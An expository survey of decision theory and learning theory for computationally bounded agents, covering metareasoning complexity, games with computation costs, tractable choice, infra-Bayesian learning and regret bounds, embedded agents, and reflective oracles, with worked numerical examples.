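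Planning the whole deliberation avoids this mistake but is hard. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities overnight. The company knows exactly how much money each additional hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the best plan spends three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5 units of money. With six hours, the best plan spends all six on the third city, saving 4 units.

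Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this allocation problem is NP-complete. Their proof uses algorithms that save nothing during a set-up phase and then save at a steady rate until they can improve no further. The company must choose which set-up phases to complete, which amounts to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. The problem is easy if every hour saves less than the previous one, since the company can give each hour to the city where it helps most. Even without that assumption, dynamic programming works well for a moderate number of hours, so the hard cases are those with very large numbers.

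In a second problem, the agent is uncertain what its deliberation will reveal. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at one of three sites, or not dig at all:

| Option | Chance of success | Value if successful | Time to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Silver | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Copper | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Not digging | certain | 1 | none |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, while the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, since copper would be worth less than the silver it has already found. If not, it should test for copper. Even choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, although each option needs at most one test. In a third problem, the agent must identify the state of the world with a limited number of questions. This problem is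 PSPACE-hard, and the proof resembles the one for planning with hidden states.

These results confirm that perfect metareasoning can require more computation than an agent has available, but Conitzer and Sandholm do not see them as an argument against metareasoning. A rough rule may provide most of the benefit. A complete assessment must also count the later uses of a computation. Sunehag points out that a resource can support later decisions, so a table that takes too much computation to build for one decision may be worth building for a thousand.

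Similar questions arise for current AI agents. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) measures wasted effort by comparing the effort an agent uses on a task with an ideal minimum. An agent might, for example, use five times what was necessary. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway use of resources among the recurring failures of deployed agents. Foster observes that operating systems can limit a program's resources but have no way to represent whether continuing to run it is worthwhile.

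### Games in which players pay for their programs

When several agents choose programs, each agent's best choice may depend on the others' choices. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends the idea of automata with state costs to all Turing machines. Each player picks a machine that takes the player's private information as input and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, such as the machine's running time, memory use or program length. A player's utility depends on everyone's actions and on these numbers.

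In one of their examples, a single player receives a random odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should find the answer however long the number is. If computation has a cost, the player should decline once the number is so long that testing it costs more than the extra dollar for a correct answer.

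Computation costs can also eliminate equilibria. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3. Suppose a machine that always plays the same action costs 1 and a machine that randomizes costs 2. A random mixture of actions never earns more on average than the best action in it, so any player who randomizes could reduce their cost by 1, without earning less, by always playing that action. Therefore, neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, at least one player is not winning and could win by switching to another action, so the game has no equilibrium.

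There is also no exact equilibrium if players can randomize without penalty but lose utility for running times above 10,000 steps. A machine that uses at most T coin flips has 2ᵀ equally likely outcomes. Since 2ᵀ is not divisible by 3, the machine cannot choose an action with probability exactly 1/3. But it can come extremely close, so the players can reach an approximate equilibrium in which neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. Halpern and Pass proved that exact equilibria exist if the game is computable, the players choose from finitely many deterministic machines, and mixing between them carries no penalty.

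Small computation costs can make some apparently irrational behaviour optimal. Halpern and Pass consider a finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each machine receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory. A player could gain 2 points by defecting only in the last round, but would have to count the rounds. If later payoffs are discounted, this gain shrinks as the game gets longer. With 100 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95, it is worth about 0.012 points at the start. If the memory needed to count rounds costs at least that much, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. This explanation doesn't need Neyman's password strategies.

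A cost for absorbing information can also explain why people put too much weight on first impressions. Suppose that an agent must guess a hidden bit, that each signal about the bit is right 70% of the time, and that the agent decides in advance how many signals to read. It guesses correctly 83.7% of the time with five signals and 87.4% with seven. If a correct guess is worth 1 and each signal costs 0.02 to read, the sixth and seventh signals together cost 0.04 but add only 0.037 to the expected payoff, so the agent should stop at five and ignore later evidence.

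The framework can explain too much, though, because any computable strategy becomes optimal if all the alternatives are costly enough. Halpern and Pass concede this but reply that people do keep strategies they know are not optimal because switching takes effort. This makes switching costs plausible, but such an explanation is weak unless one can measure the cost independently. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Halpern and Pass suggest showing players a counter of the remaining rounds. If players then behaved differently, this would suggest that keeping count had been a cost.

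### Preferences that a program can maximize

Halpern and Pass allow any cost of computation, whereas *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) assumes only that people must choose in polynomial time. Camara considers people who make many choices at once, such as shoppers or investors. Describing fifty choices with two options each takes only a hundred entries, but there are 2⁵⁰ ways to combine the options. Camara calls a person's choices rational if they always maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if a program can make them in time polynomial in the length of the description.

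Suppose first that preferences are symmetric, so that swapping the results of two choices makes no difference. Camara proved that, unless P = NP, rational choices can then be tractable only if the utility function is a sum of separate terms, u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ). A person with such a function can consider each choice in isolation, which is called narrow choice bracketing. If an investor cares only about total income, rational choices can be tractable only if the investor is also neutral towards risk. For example, if the investor's utility were the square root of total income, no fast program could always choose the best combination of investments unless P = NP.

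Camara illustrates how narrow bracketing can lead to a bad choice with a person who may receive two fruits but can eat only one before they spoil. The same coin flip determines whether each fruit arrives, and the person chooses heads or tails for each. The best plan is to choose heads for one fruit and tails for the other, which guarantees something to eat. A narrow bracketer considers each fruit separately, sees heads and tails as equally good, and may choose heads for both, which leaves nothing to eat half the time.

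The same preferences make larger problems hard. For example, an agent might have to choose "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical formula whose clauses each contain two variables. A random draw selects one clause, and each choice pays 1 if it makes that clause true and 0 otherwise. If the agent values only its highest payoff, its expected utility is the fraction of clauses that are true. To choose optimally, it must satisfy as many clauses as possible, which is the NP-hard problem MAX 2-SAT. Camara found similar reductions for every symmetric utility function that is not a sum of separate terms.

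When preferences are not symmetric, some dependence between choices is tractable. A person's choices of coat and sunscreen may both depend on where they live, but they can plan each purchase separately for every possible location and then compare locations. Camara proved that such methods work if only a limited number of choices interact. The proof of the converse, that no other rational choices are tractable, assumes a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. AI systems refuted the ordinary form in October 2026, so the converse now needs a new proof from a weaker assumption. The theorem about symmetric preferences is unaffected because it assumes only P ≠ NP.

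Experiments suggest that narrow bracketing is common. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, found that it best described 74% of subjects, while 13% considered all their choices together. This fits Camara's prediction but does not test the explanation, because polynomial time limits only how a program's running time grows as problems grow without bound. For any finite set of problems, such as those in an experiment, a program could store the best answers.

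Camara also proved, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, that for many goals choices cannot be rational, tractable and approximately optimal all at once. Fast methods can guarantee at least half of the best possible payoff, but the resulting choices do not maximize the expected value of any utility function. An observer would call these choices irrational, although the person does better by making them. In a reply to critics of worst-case analysis, *Tractable Choice* describes a method that finds the best option within a minute for 99% of problems and settles for something worse in the rest. This method is tractable and may be sensible, and it fails only the standard definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time.

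### Whether anyone can find the best program

Under bounded optimality, the agent avoids the regress, but the designer still has to find the best program. No general method can find it if the agent's lifetime is unlimited. Suppose a program F could take a description of any environment and return a bounded-optimal program for a given machine. Consider an environment in which the agent's first action is either "stop", which gives a reward of 1/2, or "go", after which the environment runs some program p and gives a reward of 1 if p ever halts. The best first action is "go" exactly when p halts. Running the program F returns until it takes its first action would therefore solve the halting problem, so F cannot exist.

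With a limited lifetime and a finite set of computable environments, F could test every program that fits in memory, but even eight megabytes can hold far too many programs to test. Russell and Subramanian admit that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve for anything much more complex than the mail sorter. Halpern and Pass also do not count the computation players need to find the best machine, and consider this appropriate when players have enough experience to know how each machine performs.

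Designers can still use the standard to compare programs they already have, and in restricted cases they can come close to the optimum. Russell and Subramanian proved that if the mail sorter's networks have to be learned from examples, the resulting sequence is probably almost as good as the best one. The loss is at most the error in learning the networks plus twice the error in estimating their quality. Selten's objection applies more strongly to a designer who faces an unfamiliar problem and has no fixed set of components or way to measure their performance.

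### The choice of machine and environments

The best program also depends on which machine and environments the designer considers. In the newspaper example, one more hour of computing moves all the effort to a different city. Changing the environments can have an even larger effect. If the player in the prime number game always receives the same number, the best machine outputs the stored answer without calculating. One can make almost any behaviour bounded-optimal by choosing environments that reward it.

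The machine is the smaller problem, because the designer usually has a particular computer in mind. Asymptotic bounded optimality also ignores constant-factor differences in speed. Russell and Subramanian speculate that such designs will stay stable across a fairly wide range of machines, provided the machine is not so small that every extra bit matters or so powerful that it can compute perfectly rational decisions.

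The choice of environments is harder to defend. The designer of a mail sorter can measure how often letters arrive and how legible the addresses are, but nobody knows the right probabilities for an agent meant to act in the world at large. The universal program does not solve this problem, because it removes only the dependence on time pressure. An agent that learns may also change the situations it later faces. Russell and Subramanian expect that if such an agent's program is too small, it will have no stable best design and will have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete.

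## Learning in a world too complex for the agent to model

A designer who does not know which environment an agent will face can give it a prior over many environments and let it learn. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but a real agent can use only hypotheses that it can work with in the time available. Its computer is also a small part of the world it is trying to describe. A complete simulation of that world would have to include the computer itself, so the agent could not run it as fast as the world changes. Any set of hypotheses the agent can use is therefore likely to be misspecified, the statistical term for a set that omits the true environment.

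### A learner that never settles

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight w. The learner's probability for the data is then always at least w times the true probability. The same kind of bound limits the errors of Solomonoff induction. If w is zero, the bound is trivial, and the learner may keep making errors forever.

Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives an example with coin flips. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and considers all biases equally likely at first. After h heads in n flips, its probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule. But the flips in fact come in runs, each twice as long as the last:

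| Run just finished | Heads so far | Flips so far | Probability of heads next | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

The estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and more data only make the learner more confident. After eight runs, it is 95% sure that the bias is between 0.28 and 0.39, but the ninth run moves its estimate to 0.67. If it always predicts the side it considers more likely, it is wrong on 85 of the first 255 flips, not counting ties. Predicting that each flip will repeat the last one would give only seven errors after the first flip.

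Misspecification is not always this harmful. If heads and tails alternate, the learner's estimate settles at 1/2, which is the best any fixed bias can do. A richer prior could also include the pattern of doubling runs. But for every computable predictor there is some sequence on which it is always wrong, so a richer prior only changes which sequences the learner predicts badly.

One reader of Gelb's essay questioned whether a learner must be able to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function gives, for any network, the size of either the largest group of nodes that are all connected to one another or the largest group with no connections between them. Both are NP-hard to compute. Yet a learner can find out which function it faces by asking for the value on a network of ten nodes that are all connected, since the answer will be 10 for the first function and 1 for the second. A reply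 called such cases contrived and argued that a set of hypotheses containing an exact description of the universe is very unlikely to be both feasible to learn and possible to write down without already knowing the universe. This is a judgement about plausible sets of hypotheses, not a theorem. Even in the network example, the learner could not quickly apply what it had learned to a large new network.

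### The learning-theoretic programme

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads a research programme to develop a general theory of intelligent agents, partly so that people can prove whether an AI design will pursue its users' goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) starts from AIXI and lists its shortcomings, the first being that it has no limit on computation. The programme seeks a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is rich enough to describe the real world. For each hypothesis, the agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the history and the hypothesis's description.

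The agent should also learn quickly. Learning theorists measure this by regret, the difference between the reward an agent could expect if it knew the true hypothesis and the reward it actually expects. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

That condition alone is too weak for a theory of efficient agents. A learner could run an exponential-time algorithm on a tiny part of its data and postpone each slow step until so many rounds have passed that the step takes only polynomial time in T. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) therefore requires regret to be at most a polynomial in the problem's size times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero.

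Some methods meet this standard for Markov decision processes with few states and no irreversible mistakes. But a world of only 20 objects with ten possible states each has 10²⁰ states. If mistakes can be irreversible, finding the best policy under uncertainty is NP-hard even with a few deterministic hypotheses.

An environment with a short description can still take a long time to learn. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after entering a 40-bit password one bit at a time, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. The environment is simple, and an agent that knew the password would need only 40 steps, but one that has to guess needs about 550 billion attempts on average. The prior must therefore favour environments whose structure the agent can discover, as well as simple ones.

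### Sets of distributions and worst cases

Infra-Bayesianism is the programme's main response to misspecification. Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor laid its foundations in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward in the worst case:

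max over actions a, min over distributions μ in the set, of E_μ[reward of a].

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this maximin rule with two urns described by Daniel Ellsberg. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The second holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. Most people value a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn more highly for the first urn than for the second, and the same is true of a bet on black. No single probability of red for the second urn explains this, because the expected values of the two bets must add up to $100 for each urn, so they can't both be lower for the second. If the agent instead considers every probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 possible for the second urn, each bet is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn.

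Randomizing can help an agent that follows this rule. If it flips a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn, its expected payoff is $50 whatever the proportions of the colours. A Bayesian agent never gains by randomizing in this way.

Credal sets can also protect an agent from somebody who predicts it. In another of Gelb's examples, a powerful predictor called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each of which has a 50% chance of the answer "yes". The agent may refuse to bet, or bet on an answer and win 1.1 if it is right and lose 1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian agent that sees no way for its guess to affect the truth expects to gain 0.05. But Omega knows the answers and the agent's guesses, and asks a question that the agent will get wrong whenever there is one. The agent is right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so it loses 0.475 per round on average.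 An agent whose credal set covers every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers declines to bet. (If it could flip a coin that Omega cannot predict, guessing at random would earn the 0.05.)

### Updating without abandoning a plan

Conditioning every distribution in a credal set on a new observation is the obvious way to update the set, but it can make an agent abandon a plan that it was right to make. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and somebody draws one ball. If the ball is yellow, the agent receives $90. Otherwise, the agent learns that it is not yellow and bets on red or black, winning $90 if it is correct.

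Before the draw, the agent's best plan is to bet on black. Black and yellow balls together make up 60 of the 90, so this plan is worth exactly $60. Planning to bet on red is worth only $30 if no ball is yellow. If the agent then hears that the ball is not yellow and conditions each distribution separately, the probability of red is at least 1/3, while the probability of black could be zero. The agent therefore switches to red, even though its plan already allowed for this news.

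Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also recording, for each distribution, the probability it gave to the observation and the reward the agent would have expected if the observation had been different. For an urn with b black balls, betting on black contributes b dollars and the case of a yellow ball contributes 60 − b, so the total is still $60. Betting on red contributes $30, for a total of 90 − b, which could be as low as $30, so the agent keeps to its plan. According to Kosoy's overview, this rule is equivalent to one described by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Unlike ordinary Bayesian updating, it makes beliefs depend on rewards in situations that never occurred.

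### Learning that every even-numbered bit is 0

A credal set can describe one regularity and leave everything else open. Suppose an agent sees one bit per round and may first bet on 0, bet on 1 or pass. A correct bet earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and passing earns nothing. Every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits come from a process that the agent cannot model. It has four hypotheses:

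| Hypothesis | Best policy in the worst case | Guaranteed points per two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every bit is 0 | Always bet on 0 | 2 |
| Every odd-numbered bit is 0 | Bet on 0 in odd rounds, otherwise pass | 1 |
| Every even-numbered bit is 0 | Bet on 0 in even rounds, otherwise pass | 1 |
| Anything can happen | Always pass | 0 |

Each hypothesis is the set of all distributions that satisfy its constraint. The third hypothesis includes distributions in which the odd-numbered bits are coin flips, the binary digits of π, or the choices of an opponent who knows the agent's program.

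The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest guarantee that the data have not refuted. If the sequence starts 0, 0, 1, the agent bets on 0 three times, winning two points and losing one. The third bit refutes the first two hypotheses, and from then on the agent bets only in even rounds. After 100 rounds it has 50 points, the same total it could have guaranteed if it had known the third hypothesis from the start. In the worst case, the first bit is 1 and the agent ends with 49 points.

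A Bayesian agent would need a complete distribution for the odd-numbered bits as well. If it used Laplace's rule for them and bet on the more likely bit, an opponent who always chose the other bit could win back in odd rounds about as much as the agent earned in even rounds.

There are other ways to learn a partial regularity besides using credal sets. As Kosoy's overview mentions, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a computable subsequence even if the rest of the sequence is uncomputable. Their theorem covers only prediction, whereas credal sets also provide a guarantee about reward.

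An agent with this guarantee can be too cautious. If the odd-numbered bits were all 1, the agent would still pass in every odd round and miss half the available points. Its regret would remain low, because regret here compares its score with the best worst-case value, not with the best score it could have achieved. Adding more specific hypotheses can help. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses may be true at once, and that an agent with low regret for all of them earns roughly what the most favourable true one guarantees. Adding the hypothesis "even-numbered bits are 0 and odd-numbered bits are 1" would solve the problem here.

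It is less clear what to add to the agent's hypotheses in a realistic world. If its only true hypothesis puts no constraint on traffic, the worst case is that every car hits it, so it never crosses a road. Its hypotheses have to exclude such disasters, but describing everything that might go wrong could take nearly as much detail as a full model. A partial remedy is to merge many detailed states into a few coarse ones and use a credal set to cover the differences within each. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes decision processes of this kind that still give performance guarantees for the detailed world.

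### Regret bounds and their cost

In the bits example, one wrong bit could refute a hypothesis, but testing constraints on probabilities requires statistical evidence. Kosoy studied how fast an agent can collect this evidence in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. Each arm has a credal set unknown to the agent. In every round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen arm's set, and the agent observes an outcome drawn from that distribution.

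One of Kosoy's examples is a program that sets a city's traffic lights every day. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is fixed but unknown. The split between the two may change unpredictably, even in response to the lights. The program only has to learn the fixed quantities and choose settings for the lights that work well for the worst split.

If V* is the highest reward per round that an agent could guarantee by knowing the true credal sets, the regret after T rounds is

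R_T = T · V* − E[total reward].

When the constraints are linear, Appel and Kosoy prove a bound of

Õ(Z · (1/s + 1) · R · √(WT)),

where the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the dimension of the space in which the constraints take their values. R and s measure how awkward the problem's geometry is, and s is small when the constraints only just touch the set of possible distributions. Kosoy's earlier bound had Z² instead of Z. A hundred times as many rounds multiplies the bound by about ten, so the average loss per round falls by a factor of ten.

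Appel and Kosoy also consider Markov decision processes in which a credal set replaces the probabilities of each transition. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT). If no policy can guarantee more than 1 point per episode, then for ten states, four actions and ten steps, this bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 points per episode after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. They use worst-case regret because regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

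These bounds limit the amount of data but not the amount of computation. Appel and Kosoy's basic method for a finite set of hypotheses resembles a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. A bettor gains wealth when its hypothesis is true and the market's predictions violate it. Total wealth is fixed, which limits how much the bettor can gain this way. With N hypotheses, the market's total squared error, in a suitable measure of distance, is at most ln(2N/δ), except with probability δ. For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this is about 19, but the agent must track a million bettors. Appel and Kosoy state that their algorithm for decision processes is not computationally efficient, and leave open whether an efficient one can match its √T growth.

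Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with a polynomial-time learner and regret of about √T. The arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary Euclidean space, and the reward and constraints are linear. The learner maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found to be possible. It then repeats two steps:

1. Choose the arm with the highest worst-case reward, where outcomes outside the ellipsoid count as possible but carry a penalty.
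2. Play that arm until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid, given the number of plays, and then enlarge the ellipsoid to take account of it.

The ellipsoid grows so much each time that only about log T enlargements are possible. If λ is the size of the penalty, each stretch between enlargements adds about λ to the total, and each round adds about another 1/λ. Over T rounds, the total is about λ log T + T/λ, which is about √T, up to logarithmic factors, when λ is √T.

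Small changes make the problem NP-hard. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, is enough. This is a serious limitation, because finite lists of outcomes are the obvious case for most applications. Letting the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces, also makes the problem NP-hard. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner would not be enough.

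### The best guess in polynomial time

Limited computation also leaves an agent uncertain about questions whose answers follow from what it already knows. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, define what the best guess would be in such cases. Suppose questions x of size n come from a known probability distribution, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time program Q,

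E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(n),

where ε(n) goes to zero at a specified rate.

An optimal estimator cannot have any systematic error that a fast program could correct. Suppose P outputs 0.7 on an easily recognized tenth of the questions, but the answer is yes for only 60% of them. An estimator that outputs 0.6 on those questions and matches P elsewhere reduces the expected squared error by 0.1² × 0.1 = 0.001. If this is true for all n, P is not optimal.

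Since no fast program can predict the next bit of a secure pseudorandom generator, the optimal estimate for that bit is 1/2, even though the earlier bits may determine it completely. Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators exist for some kinds of problem and behave much like ordinary probabilities. For example, the sum of optimal estimates for two quantities is an optimal estimate for their sum. But the definition uses average error over a known distribution, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy when an opponent picks the hardest questions.

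### An automaton inside a larger world

The infra-Bayesian models described so far treat the agent and the environment as separate. Kosoy's overview mentions an extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, for agents that do not assume they have a privileged position in the universe. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) places the agent inside the environment to formalize the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world always exceeds an agent's capacity and the agent should therefore never stop learning. The environment must be able to simulate any program, and each small part of it must follow the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its eight neighbours.

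An embedded agent is a finite automaton made of cells in an infinite grid. Some cells receive input, some hold internal state, and some produce output. If the input cells contain everything outside the automaton that can affect its internal state over a certain number of steps, the automaton is equivalent to an agent in a POMDP with infinitely many states. Adding cells makes the agent more capable, but it remains a finite part of the grid, so there are always behaviours it can't produce.

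Lewandowski and colleagues propose that such an agent should seek interactivity, defined as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

An agent's interactivity is the Kolmogorov complexity of its future behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that produces that behaviour when given the past. An agent that always does the same thing has an interactivity close to zero because both terms are small. If its next 1,000 bits of behaviour are random and unrelated to its past, both terms are about 1,000 and the difference is again close to zero. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but predictable from past experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on an agent's maximum interactivity that depend on its capacity.

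They speculate that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting. One reason to doubt this is that an agent could record 1,000 random bits and later repeat them. Its interactivity would be about 1,000, although it would have learned nothing except the bits themselves.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the experiments measure interactivity with prediction errors instead. A frozen copy of the agent's predictor and a copy that keeps learning both predict the agent's future behaviour, and interactivity is the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error. An agent that stops learning therefore scores zero by definition, which makes the theorem that such an agent is suboptimal less informative than it sounds.

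In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions and had to choose ones that a linear predictor could not yet predict but could learn to. Agents with deep linear networks produced slowly changing waves of actions and sustained their interactivity. Making the network deeper increased interactivity considerably, while making it wider helped only slightly. Agents whose networks used ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, soon collapsed into actions with no predictable pattern. The experiments had no outside environment, so the results show how well each type of network keeps learning from its own changing behaviour, but not how it would cope with a world that has more computing power than it does.

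## Predicting agents as powerful as oneself with reflective oracles

A world can also be too complex for an agent to model because it contains other agents that are just as capable. AIXI has this problem despite its unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so they exclude any environment that contains a second AIXI agent.

Programs that try to predict each other face a similar difficulty. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, illustrate it with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the other, the switcher, wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ever ends.

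No better method of prediction could work for both players. If the matcher is going to choose heads and the switcher predicts this, the switcher will choose tails. But a matcher that predicted the switcher's choice would have chosen tails too. Giving both players a halting oracle does not help, because such an oracle cannot solve the halting problem for programs that use it.

Game theorists avoid the problem by letting players randomize. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. But this does not explain how agents would come to play that way if they treat each other as part of an environment they have to learn about.

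### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a partial explanation in 1993. They considered players who repeat a game forever, see each other's actions and always choose a best response to their beliefs. If each player's prior contains a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than epsilon by changing strategy.

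The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a certain round (or forever) and then defects, but starts defecting permanently before that round if the opponent defects. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class.

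This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat to the class. With the payoffs used earlier, suppose each round counts half as much as the one before. The best response to tit-for-tat is then to defect first and alternate between cooperation and defection afterward, which is worth about 6.67 points, compared with 6 for steady cooperation or steady defection. No strategy in the enlarged class does this. Adding the alternating strategy would change the players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which might again be missing from the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the solution as a fixed point, a class that already contains the optimal agents defined over it. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each of its members positive probability.

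### Why large classes seemed impossible

John Nachbar proved that for many repeated games, including matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of the following properties. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list them as:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
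- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** the class always contains a response within epsilon of the best.

The conflict is easiest to see when all strategies are deterministic. Suppose the matcher uses program A. The switcher can use a simple modification of A that computes A's next choice from the game so far and makes the opposite one, so the switcher wins every round. If A had learned to predict this opponent, it could have matched every choice and won. So A either fails to learn or fails to respond well to what it has learned.

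Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. They changed the payoffs by small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and the random changes make the probability of such a tie zero. Neither player therefore randomizes. But a player who learns to predict a deterministic opponent can exploit it, so the players cannot both be rational and learn to predict each other.

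### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a new kind of oracle to deal with this circularity. It answers questions about machines that can flip coins and can query the same oracle. Each query consists of a machine M and a rational number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For machines that always halt and output 0 or 1, an oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

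- If Pr(M outputs 1) > p, the answer is yes.
- If Pr(M outputs 1) < p, the answer is no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. An agent can use the oracle to predict a machine without running it. The agent first asks about p = 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. After ten queries, it knows the probability to within about 0.001.

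The definition also covers machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5. Its answer changes from yes to no somewhere between these values, but the definition does not specify where. In effect, the oracle treats the machine as if it always halted and divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs.

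A machine can also query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because M would never output 1, and wrong if it always answered no, because M would always output 1.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so x would be 1 and M would never output 1. If 1 − x were below 1/2, x would have to be 0 and M would always output 1. The only consistent value is x = 1/2, where M outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random. If M used a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.3.

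### Why a reflective oracle exists

This reasoning settles one query, but an oracle must answer infinitely many queries consistently. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that this is possible by considering two infinite tables. One gives the probability of a yes for each query, and the other gives the probability that each machine outputs 1. The tables may start with arbitrary numbers, which one can revise as follows:

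1. For each machine, look at its next step. If it flips a coin, average the entries for the two machines it could become (a machine in a new state counts as a new machine). If it queries the oracle, weight those entries by the probability of each answer. If it halts with 1 or 0, enter that number.
2. For each query, enter 1 if the machine's probability is above p and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.

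A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if this revision can leave the pair unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such a pair exists using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. John Nash had used the original theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

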